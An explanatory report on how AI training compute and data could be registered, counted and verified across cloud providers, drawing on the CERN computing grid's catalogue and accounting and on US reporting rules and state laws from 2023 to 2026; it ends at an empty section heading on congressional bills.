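# Registering and accounting for AI training data and compute across cloud providers

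## What would be registered and how training compute is counted

Registering AI training data and compute means declaring to a public authority which datasets and how much computing power went into a model. Governments and researchers have proposed such registers because large developers often rent machines, sometimes from several companies at once. An entry tied to the model, the dataset or the chip would still apply after a developer changed suppliers, unlike a rule that depends on one supplier.

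A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program feeds the model text as tokens (words or parts of words), has it predict the next token, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. This takes a dataset, many accelerators (chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's H100) and usually weeks of running time. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the main training stage of Beam, a model whose parameters anyone can download, used 23.8 trillion tokens and ran for 21.9 days on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips.

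### Who holds the records

The developer has the most complete information about a training run, since it holds the dataset, the code, the parameter count and a log of the run. It has commercial reasons to keep most of this private.

A cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power on machines it operates, sees the same run from outside. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, read the privacy policies of large and small providers and held six interviews with them. Providers already record which hardware each customer requested and for how many hours, for billing, and customers can hardly alter these figures. Providers also monitor power draw and network traffic, but they do not normally look at a customer's code or data.

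A colocation operator has even less information, because it rents space, power and cooling to tenants who own the machines. Its records are little more than a lease and electricity meter readings, and it often cannot tell what the machines are running.

The chip seller's invoices and shipping papers describe the chips only at the time of sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia sells some chips directly, some through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and some through a few large distributors that supply a scattered network of resellers. Each resale puts another company between the maker and the data centre. The US government's export files add up shipments over time, so they also don't show which chips are in a building today.

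In practice, these roles overlap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, notes in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. But Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to parent companies that own enormous amounts of hardware. In these cases the developer and the provider are effectively one firm, so no outside provider has an invoice to compare with the developer's account. Heim and colleagues therefore argue that duties on providers should also cover computing power that a company supplies to itself.

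A project can also be spread across cloud providers. For a later stage of Beam's training, Reflection AI ran the model's practice environments on more than 20 clusters in two clouds and four regions, so one provider's bills would have covered only part of the work.

### Registration, accounting, verification and enforcement

Discussions of AI registers often conflate four activities, each of which can be done without the others. Registration is declaring a model, dataset, chip or training run to an authority that keeps a list. Accounting is adding up the computing power used and matching the total to declared uses. Verification is checking a declaration against evidence that the declarer does not control. Enforcement is acting against someone who breaks the rules, for example by fining them or cutting off their access to machines.

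Suppose a developer tells a ministry that it trained a model on 20,000 chips for a month. This registers the training run, but the entry may be false. An official can account for the compute by multiplying the figures, but the total is only as accurate as the declaration. Asking the cloud provider for its billing records to check the declaration would be verification. If the developer lied, it would still face no consequences until someone with the legal power to act did so.

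Heim and colleagues make similar distinctions for cloud providers. They treat reporting to government as a separate duty, since a provider can keep records for years and hand them over only under a warrant. They also want to keep verification separate from enforcement. A regulator may order a provider to cut off access because of intelligence the provider never saw, while a breach the provider finds may call for a milder response. Avellar and Grunewald likewise say that their ten proposed methods for checking chip exports detect violations, and that an investigation and a penalty have to follow.

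### Control points, and why data is harder than compute

A control point is an unavoidable step in an activity where an authority can enforce a rule. At an airport boarding gate, for example, a passenger who fails the identity check does not fly. For large models, the obvious candidate is access to accelerators.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why compute suits this purpose. Large clusters are detectable because they fill big buildings and use a lot of electricity. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if only by unplugging it. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply is also concentrated, since a handful of firms dominate the design and manufacture of advanced chips and the equipment that makes them. When compute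 is rented, the provider also has to meter use in order to charge for it, which makes counting easier.

According to the same work, finding a data centre does not reveal which models are running inside it, and developers who learned to train models across many smaller sites would be harder to spot.

Data has few of these properties. Once someone has published a dataset, others can copy it at almost no cost, and deleting the original leaves the copies in place. Sastry and colleagues call this the "copy problem". Two developers can also use the same data at the same time, which they cannot do with the same chip.

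Ordinary preparation makes the data even harder to trace, because it changes the data before training starts. For Beam, Reflection AI removed duplicates, converted the text into numerical codes, packed pieces of different documents into single training sequences, and copied the result from cloud storage to disks beside the cluster. The files carried notes on where each piece came from, but those notes belong to the developer, and anyone who copies or merges the text can leave them out. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that without direct access to a customer's code and data, a provider could not verify what data the customer had trained on.

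### Counting from the model

Training compute is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A count of FLOP measures work done, while FLOP per second measures speed. According to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), an H100 with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second can do at most about 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour.

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two ways to reach a total for a whole training run, and the European Commission (2025) sets out a model-based and a hardware-based approach in its guidelines as well. The model-based one needs only two figures:

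training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. Passing the token forward through the model takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward from the error to find out how to adjust each parameter takes about twice as many, which brings the total to six. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) calls this the standard approximation for dense models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token.

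For a model with 200 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.7 × 10^13) = 2.04 × 10^25 FLOP

That is a large run, but the largest one Epoch AI listed in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 25 times as much compute (about 5 × 10^26 FLOP).

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and the formula should count only this active fraction. *UberWeb* (2026) lists a model called Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, trained on 17 trillion tokens. The correct result is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An official who used the full 400 billion would get 4.1 × 10^25, about thirty times too much, and would wrongly put the model above the 10^25 threshold in European law. A registration form that asks for "parameters" without specifying total or active will eventually lead to this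 mistake.

### Counting from the hardware

The other method ignores the model and looks at the machines:

training compute ≈ chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a workload achieves. It is always well below 100 per cent in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Take 20,000 H100s running at 40 per cent for 30 days, which is 2,592,000 seconds:

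20,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 × 2,592,000 = 2.05 × 10^25 FLOP

This is within 1 per cent of the total from the model, as it should be if both describe the same run. A regulator can check one total against the other because the inputs come from different sources. The developer holds the parameter and token counts, and the provider holds the number of chips and the hours. A regulator with only one set of inputs cannot make this comparison. Outsiders often have even less information. When Epoch AI compiled a list of models above 10^25 FLOP, several developers had disclosed too little for a direct estimate.

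Utilisation is the weak point in this calculation. With the same 20,000 chips and the same dates, the total falls by a quarter to 1.54 × 10^25 FLOP if utilisation was really 30 per cent, and rises by a quarter to 2.56 × 10^25 if it was 50 per cent. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large runs, and *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38 to 43 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.1 on H100s. Where a provider cannot measure utilisation, Avellar and Grunewald would let it apply a default.

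Beam shows that a default can be far from the measured value. Its developer measured an average utilisation of 18 per cent of each chip's peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second. Only 77 per cent of the 21.9 days went into work that was kept in the final model. Crashes, restarts and other uses of the cluster took up the rest. The table applies both formulas to the published figures.

| Method | Inputs | Training compute |
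|---|---|---|
| Model | 23.4 billion active parameters, 23.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Hardware, with the developer's logs | 18% utilisation, 77% of the 21.9 days | 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Hardware, without the downtime log | 18% utilisation, all 21.9 days | 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Hardware, with a default | 40% utilisation, all 21.9 days | 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP |

The hardware count comes within about 8 per cent of the model count when it uses the developer's own logs, but it is three times too high when it uses only the chips, the dates and a default utilisation of 40 per cent. The same default would undercount the compute of a developer that achieves 50 per cent. Whoever sets the default therefore decides which developers are overcounted and which are undercounted. A single figure may not suit even one project, since utilisation on Beam fell to 13.7 per cent and then 7.7 per cent in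 later stages that trained the model on longer texts.

Nvidia quotes a peak speed of 360 × 10^15 FLOP per second for a rack of 72 GB200 chips, but this is the "sparse" speed, which assumes that the chips can skip part of the arithmetic. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) notes that the dense speed is half of that, or 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second per chip. Using the quoted speed in the formula for an ordinary run therefore doubles the result. Peak speed also depends on the number format, because chips process shorter, less precise numbers faster.

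### What belongs in the count

Neither formula specifies which work to include. After its main training stage, Beam went through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program rewards successes. This stage used about 10,500 chips for around four weeks, or roughly 294,000 chip-days, compared with 135,000 for the main stage. Counting only the main stage would omit about two-thirds of the chip time that the two stages used together.

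The factor of 6 also doesn't apply, because the model first has to generate the attempts it trains on. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* adds one forward pass for generating the attempts and another for comparing them with a reference model. If the reference model is the same size as the model being trained, the total is about 10 FLOP per parameter for each generated token.

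Developers have a reason to count narrowly when legal duties depend on the total. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted budget of $6 million. Its developer made it partly by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, in this case DeepSeek-R1. The $6 million leaves out the cost of training the teacher. Casper and colleagues would count everything the developer spent in developing the final system, including data preparation, teacher models and discarded work. Their total would include the steps that Beam's engineers lost to crashes and had to repeat, which the model formula leaves out.

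Proponents of a broad count of training compute would exempt existing resources that anyone can use for free, as well as work done only to reduce risks to society. To prevent misuse of these exemptions, they propose an itemised report that shows the calculation and justification for each activity. In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended a narrower count that leaves out the compute used to train a teacher model. Proponents of the broad count accept that it makes more work for developers and gives regulators sensitive information. Some cases will stay unclear under either approach, such as basic research that later contributes to several models.

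How much a register can do depends on what it records, which could be a model, a dataset, a chip or an amount of compute, and on who reports it. It also depends on who can check the report against evidence that the reporting party does not control, and on which actions require an entry, such as launching a model or shipping a chip.

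## The physics grid at CERN: a dataset catalogue shared by many computing sites

The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG) is a network of computing centres that store and analyse data from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. The centres belong to universities and laboratories with their own budgets and administrators, but each large experiment keeps a single catalogue of its datasets across all the centres it uses, and the grid measures processor time at every centre in the same unit. An AI register that covered several cloud providers would need a similar shared catalogue and a common unit for compute.

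According to WLCG's public website, the grid currently has more than 170 centres in over 40 countries, with over a million processor cores and 2 exabytes of storage (an exabyte is a million terabytes). Other counts of centres are lower, at around 160 in WLCG's *Welcome to the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid* and more than 140 in Litmaath (2026), *WLCG evolution towards the High-Luminosity LHC*.

### How the catalogue works

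The catalogue software is called Rucio. According to CERN's *Rucio crosses the exabyte horizon*, the ATLAS experiment began using it in December 2014 and the CMS experiment moved to it later. Each experiment now uses Rucio to manage more than an exabyte of data, in its own catalogue.

*Rucio* (Barisits, Beermann and colleagues, 2019) describes a catalogue in which every file has an identifier made of two parts, a scope (a section of the catalogue, such as one user's files or one year's detector data) and a name. Files form datasets, and datasets form containers, which have identifiers of the same kind. Nobody can reuse an identifier, even after the file is gone, and anyone who changes the data has to give the new version a new name. Otherwise a physicist could unknowingly repeat an old analysis on different data.

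The catalogue also records where each copy of a file is. To add a new file, the user's software normally registers the file, registers the copy, uploads it, and then adds a rule that protects the copy from deletion. The data centre doesn't have to install any Rucio software, because the catalogue holds the address and access method of each storage area. In October 2024 the ATLAS catalogue listed 1.24 billion files and 1.35 billion copies in 346 storage areas (Lassnig, 2024, *ATLAS & Rucio*).

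These replication rules determine where copies go. Each rule specifies the data, the permitted locations, the number of copies and how long to keep them, for example two copies of Alice's analysis in the United States for 48 hours. Rucio checks which copies already exist, orders transfers for any that are missing, and blocks deletion until the rule ends. If two users place rules on the same copy, Rucio counts its full size against both users' storage quotas. Total quota usage therefore reflects what users have requested, and it can exceed the amount of data physically on the disks.

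Rucio detects damage by storing a checksum for each file, a short code calculated from its contents, and checking the file against it whenever someone opens or moves the file. If they don't match, Rucio can mark the copy as bad and fetch another. Adler32, one of the two checksum methods, is good at catching accidental damage, but someone could deliberately construct a different file with the same code. Schemes for proving which data trained a model therefore need stronger codes.

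### Counting processor time

Each site keeps a log of the jobs it runs. A program called APEL extracts the processor time from this log and sends it to a central database. The database supplies the public accounting portal of EGI, a European federation of computing grids. EGI's *MAN09 Accounting data publishing* recommends sending the data daily. The sending machine identifies itself with a digital certificate, which shows where a record came from but not whether it is accurate.

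Sites can send a record of each job or only a running total for the month, and EGI prefers totals. By June 2026, 135 of 141 sites were sending totals (Corbett, 2026, *Accounting plans for the ENSURE project*). Totals are easier to process but give a checker less to examine. Around the 10th of each month, WLCG collects the previous month's figures and asks site administrators to check them and submit corrections. The resulting reports cover processors, disk and tape but not accelerators such as GPUs, although Corbett's planned replacement for APEL is meant to accept data on them.

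An hour on an old processor and an hour on a new one are different amounts of work, so the grid multiplies processor time by a speed score:

computing delivered = processor-seconds used × site benchmark

The site benchmark is the average score of the site's servers, weighted by the number of each type. Suppose a site has 300 old servers that score 10 per core and 100 new ones that score 20, all with the same number of cores. Its benchmark is 12.5, so the site is credited with 12.5 million units for a million processor-seconds. If it replaces another 100 old servers with new ones, the true average rises to 15. Until someone updates the benchmark, the site will receive a sixth less credit than it should.

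The scores come from HEPScore23, a benchmark that the grid released in April 2023. It runs seven real programs from physics experiments, three times each, and takes about three and a half hours on the reference server (Giordano, Barbet and colleagues, 2023, *HEPScore*). Repeated runs on the same machine agree to within 1 per cent. The benchmark replaced one from 2009 that was based on commercial test programs and had become a poorer guide to the speed of newer physics software. Timing real programs avoids relying on a chip's advertised peak speed, which caused trouble in the FLOP calculations for Beam. But the score only measures how fast a server runs particle physics software, so a register of AI training would need its own test programs.

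Until recently nobody could directly check the speeds that sites declared. In *Optimisation of ATLAS computing resource usage through a modern HEP Benchmark Suite*, Szczepanek, Giordano and colleagues (2025) did so by sending the HEPScore23 benchmark to ATLAS sites as an ordinary job every four hours. They ran 187,045 of these jobs at 139 sites, using 0.06 per cent of total running time. At 32 per cent of the 72 sites with complete data, the measured speed differed from the declared one by more than 25 per cent, the margin they allowed for measurement error.

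The main cause was outdated records. Administrators had set up 80 per cent of the job queues by copying existing ones, and half still had the old queue's speed figure. One queue of newer chips was nearly twice as fast as declared, while another with processors from 2012 was slower than declared. Across all sites, weighted by use, the machines were 6 per cent faster than the records showed, so on balance the sites were claiming too little. This suggests the sites were honest, but a third of them had badly wrong entries even in a system where few people had any reason to lie.

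The processor time can also be wrong. An earlier comparison by WLCG's accounting task force found that the EGI portal's figures for CMS were 30 to 40 per cent lower than the experiment's own. The task force had expected a gap of no more than 1 per cent. Some mismatches have harmless causes, such as sites adjusting their running times for processor speed before reporting them. WLCG built a tool to compare the two sets of accounts, but according to CERN slides on its replacement, sites made little use of it and nobody was centrally responsible for investigating differences. Corbett's timetable schedules the link between the new accounting system and the experiments' own accounts for 2029.

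### Comparing the catalogue with what is in storage

Rucio's developers call a file "lost" if the catalogue lists it but it is missing from storage, and "dark" if it is in storage but has no catalogue entry. Dark files take up space that the quotas don't show.

Finding either kind takes more than comparing two lists, because files arrive and disappear while the lists are being made. Barisits and colleagues describe a method that uses three lists. If a site lists its files on Tuesday, the software compares that list with the catalogue as it stood on Monday and on Wednesday. A file that was in the catalogue on both days but is not on the site's list is lost. A file on the site's list that was in the catalogue on neither day is dark. Any other difference is probably a file that was arriving or being removed.

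In the ATLAS version, the site's own administrators supply the list of what is in storage, so a site could hide a file by leaving it off. The CMS version scans the storage instead, according to CERN slides. CMS then copies missing files again and quarantines dark files before deleting them. *CMS Data Management*, by Manrique and Amado, explains that the software stops and waits for an administrator if either kind exceeds 5 per cent of the files at a location. This guards against a faulty scan setting off a mass deletion. *Analysis of data integrity and storage quality of a distributed storage system* (2021) reports that the ALICE experiment checks random samples because reading all of its roughly 200 petabytes would take too many resources.

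There appears to be no published mismatch rate for the whole grid. The most detailed single-site figures come from Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Archive Consistency US ATLAS Tier 1* (2022), which compared about 42 million catalogue entries with the laboratory's tape archive and the disks in front of it.

| Result at Brookhaven, April 2022 | Files |
|---|---|
| Listed in the catalogue | 42,241,706 |
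| Listed, but missing or not matching | 12,312 (0.029%) |
| On tape, but not in the catalogue | 800,996 |

Missing files were very rare, and the catalogue already marked 11,278 of them as unavailable and only 901 as available. Dark files, which are on disk but not in the catalogue, were about 65 times as common as missing or mismatched ones. An earlier check of Brookhaven's disks, recorded in CERN meeting notes, found a million dark files in one storage area and 120,000 in another. This pattern suits physicists, who mainly need to know that a listed file exists, but someone enforcing a rule on AI would worry most about unlisted files.

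A catalogue can also match the storage exactly even when intended copies were never made. Lassnig reported in 2024 that ATLAS had failed to copy about 60 petabytes to tape over three years because of an overlooked setting. Jobs kept using the data, so it stayed on disk and nobody noticed. The catalogue listed the files' locations correctly, but there was no rule to make the tape copies.

### Renting machines from Google

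From July 2022, ATLAS ran a site on Google's cloud for 15 months to test whether rented machines could work like any other part of the grid. The ATLAS Collaboration (2024) concluded in *Total cost of ownership and evaluation of Google cloud resources* that they could. Engineers connected Google's storage to Rucio, and jobs elsewhere on the grid could read from it as they would from a university's disks. ATLAS paid a flat fee of $849,458, or about $56,600 a month.

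That also made it expensive. Google charges nothing for incoming data, but its list price for outgoing data was $45 to $85 per terabyte, compared with $20 to store a terabyte for a month. The contract was based on no more than 0.7 petabytes leaving each month. By November 2022, about 4 petabytes were leaving each month, which would have cost at least $180,000 a month at list price. Over the whole project, outgoing data made up 46 per cent of the cost at list prices, compared with 28 per cent for computing and 20 per cent for storage. Outgoing data's share reached 63 per cent when ATLAS used the site to reprocess collision data.

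The flat fee protected ATLAS from these bills, but a later contract might take the heavy use into account. The team reduced the traffic by changing two settings in Rucio. One deleted files as soon as their rules expired, and the other made Google's storage look very distant, so jobs elsewhere fetched their data from other sites. Outgoing traffic fell from more than 200 terabytes on some days to less than 10.

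Google's billing console gave ATLAS a daily cost for each service, and ATLAS's own software logged every job it ran on Google's machines. ATLAS had less information about the hardware. It could see only the processors' clock speed and cache size, because the exact model was masked. Both hardware figures stayed the same throughout, which ATLAS took as a sign of stable performance. It expected HEPScore to provide better evidence later.

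Some of the grid's usual checks did not work with Google's systems. Google's storage did not allow the checksum test that Rucio normally uses for safe uploads, so developers had to adapt the software. Google was also outside the federation whose certificates grid sites use to identify themselves. The engineers got around this by giving a Google machine a fake address under CERN's name, then obtaining a CERN certificate for that address. This was harmless among partners, but it shows that someone could get the certificate system to certify a machine in someone else's data centre.

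ATLAS could extend the catalogue to Google because ATLAS, as the customer, kept the entries itself. Google only had to provide storage and machines and bill for them. In AI training the customer is the developer, so a register built this way would depend on entries kept by the party the regulator wants to check.

### Why sites comply

Sites keep the catalogue accurate mainly because their jobs depend on it. When ATLAS's job-management software, PanDA, sends a job to a site, it requests the input files from Rucio. *Data Management System Analysis for Distributed Computing Workloads* (2025) describes how Rucio copies any missing files to the site and confirms they are accessible before the job starts. Rucio also registers the job's output. Jobs cannot find a file that has no catalogue entry, and the clean-up software will eventually delete it.

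Sites also want credit for what they provide. The grid asks each country to contribute according to the size of its research community, and sites pledge storage to the experiments once a year. The monthly accounts go to the funding agencies, so a site that fails to report its work appears to have delivered less than it did. A site might also exaggerate its work for the same reason.

Very little would stop a dishonest site from misreporting its work. WLCG's *The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid input to the ESPP24-26* describes a "trust framework" with a thin management layer, and an earlier WLCG strategy paper reports 66 memoranda of understanding signed by funding agencies. The system assumes that sites are honest and was not built to regulate them. A site could inflate its monthly totals before sending them. It could probably also learn to recognise the benchmark jobs, which are identical and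 arrive every four hours, and run them on its fastest machines. The catalogue does not cover work that a site does for other customers on storage that Rucio does not manage.

Physicists have to use the catalogue because they would lose access to the collider's data if they bypassed it. AI developers usually have their own copies of their training data, so a register would need to be enforced at some other point to be as hard to bypass.

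## The United States, 2023 to 2026: reporting rules that lapsed and the bills proposed since

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department began collecting reports from companies that train the largest AI models or own the largest computing clusters. An executive order required these reports, and the next president cancelled the order a year later. California and New York have since passed laws covering the largest developers, and members of Congress have proposed several more. Most of these laws and bills deal with safety plans and accidents and require little information about data or compute.

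### What Executive Order 14110 required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to require reports on "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Developers had to report any current or planned training, who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to elicit harmful behaviour. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

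The order set temporary thresholds for these reports and told the department to replace them with its own:

| What had to be reported | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Most models | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| Models trained primarily on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second, in a single data centre, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second |

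The cluster threshold equals the peak speed of about 101,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of that size would take 29 days to reach 10^26 operations.

The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which includes DNA and protein sequences written as letters, was a thousand times lower than the general one, and 1,000 H100s could reach it in three days. Beam's main training stage, at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, fell far short of the general threshold, but the same run on mostly DNA sequences would have been 33 times the lower one. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI built for a high-risk field can be dangerous even if it is too small to cross a general threshold, which is a reason to treat biological models differently.

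The lower threshold was harder to apply because an official had to know what the model was trained on as well as how much compute it used. Section 4.2 doesn't say what share of the data makes it "primarily" biological, or whether to measure that share in files or tokens. The order did not require a list of datasets, so the department would have had to take the developer's word for which threshold applied.

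The cluster reports would have given officials only a rough check on developers. The order required owners to report a cluster's capacity but not who had used it or for how long, so officials could not have matched its hours to declared training runs. They could only have compared the declared runs with the cluster's capacity. For example, a cluster exactly at the threshold, running at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days, can do about 3 × 10^26 operations, enough for three reportable runs. If its only user declared five runs in that period, the reports would be inconsistent.

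### Identity checks on foreign cloud customers

Executive Order 14110 also covered foreign developers who rent American machines. In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, proposed a rule to carry out this part, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would require US cloud providers to check the identity of foreign customers and to report when one trained a large model. The identity checks came from a January 2021 order about foreign hackers who rent American servers, and the reporting duty came from Executive Order 14110.

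Executive Order 14110 called for rules that also covered foreign resellers, since a foreign customer could otherwise rent through a middleman. Resellers would have to record each customer's name, address, means of payment and contact details, along with the internet addresses used to reach the account. They would also have to report large training runs to the US provider, which would pass the reports to the Commerce Department. If a reseller refused, the provider would have to stop it from selling the service. The United States could then enforce the rules abroad, because resellers depended on American providers for their supply.

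The order's temporary definition of a reportable run had a serious gap because it required both a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train and a cluster that could reach 10^20 operations per second. A foreign developer could rent 50,000 H100s, about half the cluster threshold, and reach 10^26 operations in 59 days at 40 per cent utilisation without triggering a report. A developer that split the work between two providers would be even harder to notice. The definition also had no lower threshold for biological data.

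Several groups objected to the proposal. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, questioned the legal authority for the rule, which would have required providers to hand over customer records routinely. CDT (2024) pointed out that the Stored Communications Act requires the government to get a subpoena, court order or warrant before obtaining such records. It also warned that storing so much identity data would attract thieves.

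ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a technology policy think tank, argued that the measures would be ineffective and would make American cloud companies less competitive. Feldgoise and Dohmen's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* supported the identity checks but asked the bureau to delay requiring reports on AI training until allied countries adopted matching rules. This is a strong objection, since customers could otherwise avoid a report by renting from a provider in another country.

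### Quarterly reports from developers and cluster owners

In September 2024 the bureau proposed a second rule, this time for American developers and cluster owners. It had already issued a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models, according to the notice of the proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). The law firm WSGR reports that major developers and compute providers had responded. The new rule would have made this one-off survey a regular process.

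Each quarter, a company would have told the bureau about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including any planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company had to answer within 30 days. WSGR expected the questions to cover the company's computing hardware, security and red-team results, but didn't list the contents of training datasets as a likely topic. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to keep filing for seven more quarters, confirming each time that nothing had changed.

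The bureau kept the 10^26 threshold for models and planned a separate survey for biological ones. It changed the definition of a cluster to require network links faster than 300 gigabits per second and to count computing speed "without sparsity". Without the sparsity wording, two owners of identical machines could have reached different answers about whether to report, depending on whether they used the chips' sparse or dense speed.

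The rule's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which helps the government keep the defence industry supplied. The justification in the notice was therefore that the armed forces and their suppliers would need reliable AI, and that officials had to know who was building it. The act allows the government to inspect a company's records and premises and to take sworn testimony. The government could have used these powers to verify what a company reported, but the routine process in the notice relied on the company's own answers.

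In the notice, the department called the information "extremely sensitive" and promised to keep it confidential. Cost was a weaker objection here than for the cloud rule, since the department expected the thresholds to cover no more than 15 companies, all with plenty of resources. Commenting on the reporting requirements in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for*, Chaudhry (2024) wanted the bureau to go further and set up a chip registry to track large collections of hardware.

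Others objected to the thresholds themselves. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, criticised the use of computing power to decide who must report. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that any threshold based on training compute may soon be out of date. They say a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the compute used to run it, and a count of training operations includes neither. They propose regulating large AI companies as a whole, as American law already does in insurance and finance. Such a rule wouldn't depend on a FLOP count, but it could miss a small company that trains a dangerous model.

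### What was left after January 2025

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The quarterly reporting rule was still a proposal then. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, listed it as unfinished in November 2024, and no final version appears to have followed. Officials had only the answers to a survey from a year earlier and no regular way to update them.

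The cloud proposal's duty to report foreign training runs depended on the cancelled order, but its identity checks also rested on the January 2021 order, which President Trump signed at the end of his first term. The department could still have finalized the identity checks, although there appears to be no final version of them either. A licensing rule of November 2026 now covers renting chips abroad.

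In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary government vetting of advanced models. A developer can decline to take part without breaking any reporting rule. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order does not require formal licensing.

### The case for a national registry

Researchers had proposed a more permanent system before Executive Order 14110 was issued. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) argued in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that governments knew only what AI companies chose to disclose. They called for a law that would require developers to register models above a certain size and ban anyone from offering or using an unregistered one. McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, worked out the idea in detail the following year.

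In their plan, a developer would register a model before releasing it to the public and check the entry twice a year. The entry would cover much of what an AI register of data and compute needs:

- the number of parameters
- the compute used in training, retraining and later stages
- the amount, type and origin of the training data
- the hardware used
- security measures and the results of safety tests

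The paper recommends tracking size, compute and data separately, since each is only a rough guide to what a model can do. It proposes setting the entry threshold just above the models available at the time. Related models could share an entry, so developers would not have to file a full form for every variant.

To protect trade secrets, the registry would hold only descriptions, while the developer would keep the weights and training files. Hadfield and colleagues propose that companies disclose these descriptions only to the government, under a duty of confidentiality. McKernon and colleagues would also have the government run the registry with little outsourcing and collect only information with a clear use. They acknowledge that a leak could help competitors and show less careful developers how to train a powerful model.

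For enforcement, McKernon and colleagues rely mainly on "injunctive action" and secondarily on fines. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. Here the law would forbid other companies to use unregistered models, so business customers would ask for proof of registration before buying. A developer that failed to register would lose sales, whereas a rich company might be willing to pay a fine. The fines would still be large because they would be a percentage of the developer's annual turnover.

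This registry would be a useful control point for models that companies sell. It would do less about models that developers use only internally, because no customer would ask for proof. It would also require an entry only at release, which is late compared with Executive Order 14110, which covered training that a company was still planning.

A customer can also confirm that an entry exists without knowing whether it is true. Hadfield and colleagues would remove a model from the registry if its developer lied, but someone would first have to discover the lie. McKernon and colleagues compare their plan with the US register of organisations that handle dangerous germs and toxins. Inspectors visit those organisations to confirm what they declared, and officials run background checks on key staff. The AI registry would start without compulsory licences or safety standards and mostly collect information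 that developers already have. Audits might come later, but until then there would be little verification of what developers report.

McKernon and colleagues also say that detailed or frequent reports could slow development, particularly if the rules later covered start-ups, and that the government would need money and skilled staff to read them. A short form reduces both problems but gives officials fewer details to compare when they suspect an entry is false.

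### State laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the cancelled order. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the main duties. Developers above the threshold must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

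The law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers, including for false statements about their compliance. A developer has to count its training compute to know whether the law applies, but the duties listed do not include filing that total or a list of datasets. If the developer left out the compute used for a teacher model or failed runs, the state might never find out that it had crossed the threshold.

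New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a federal draft released in June 2026 would have overridden this law and other state rules on how companies build models. The override would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

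### The bills before Congress in December 2026

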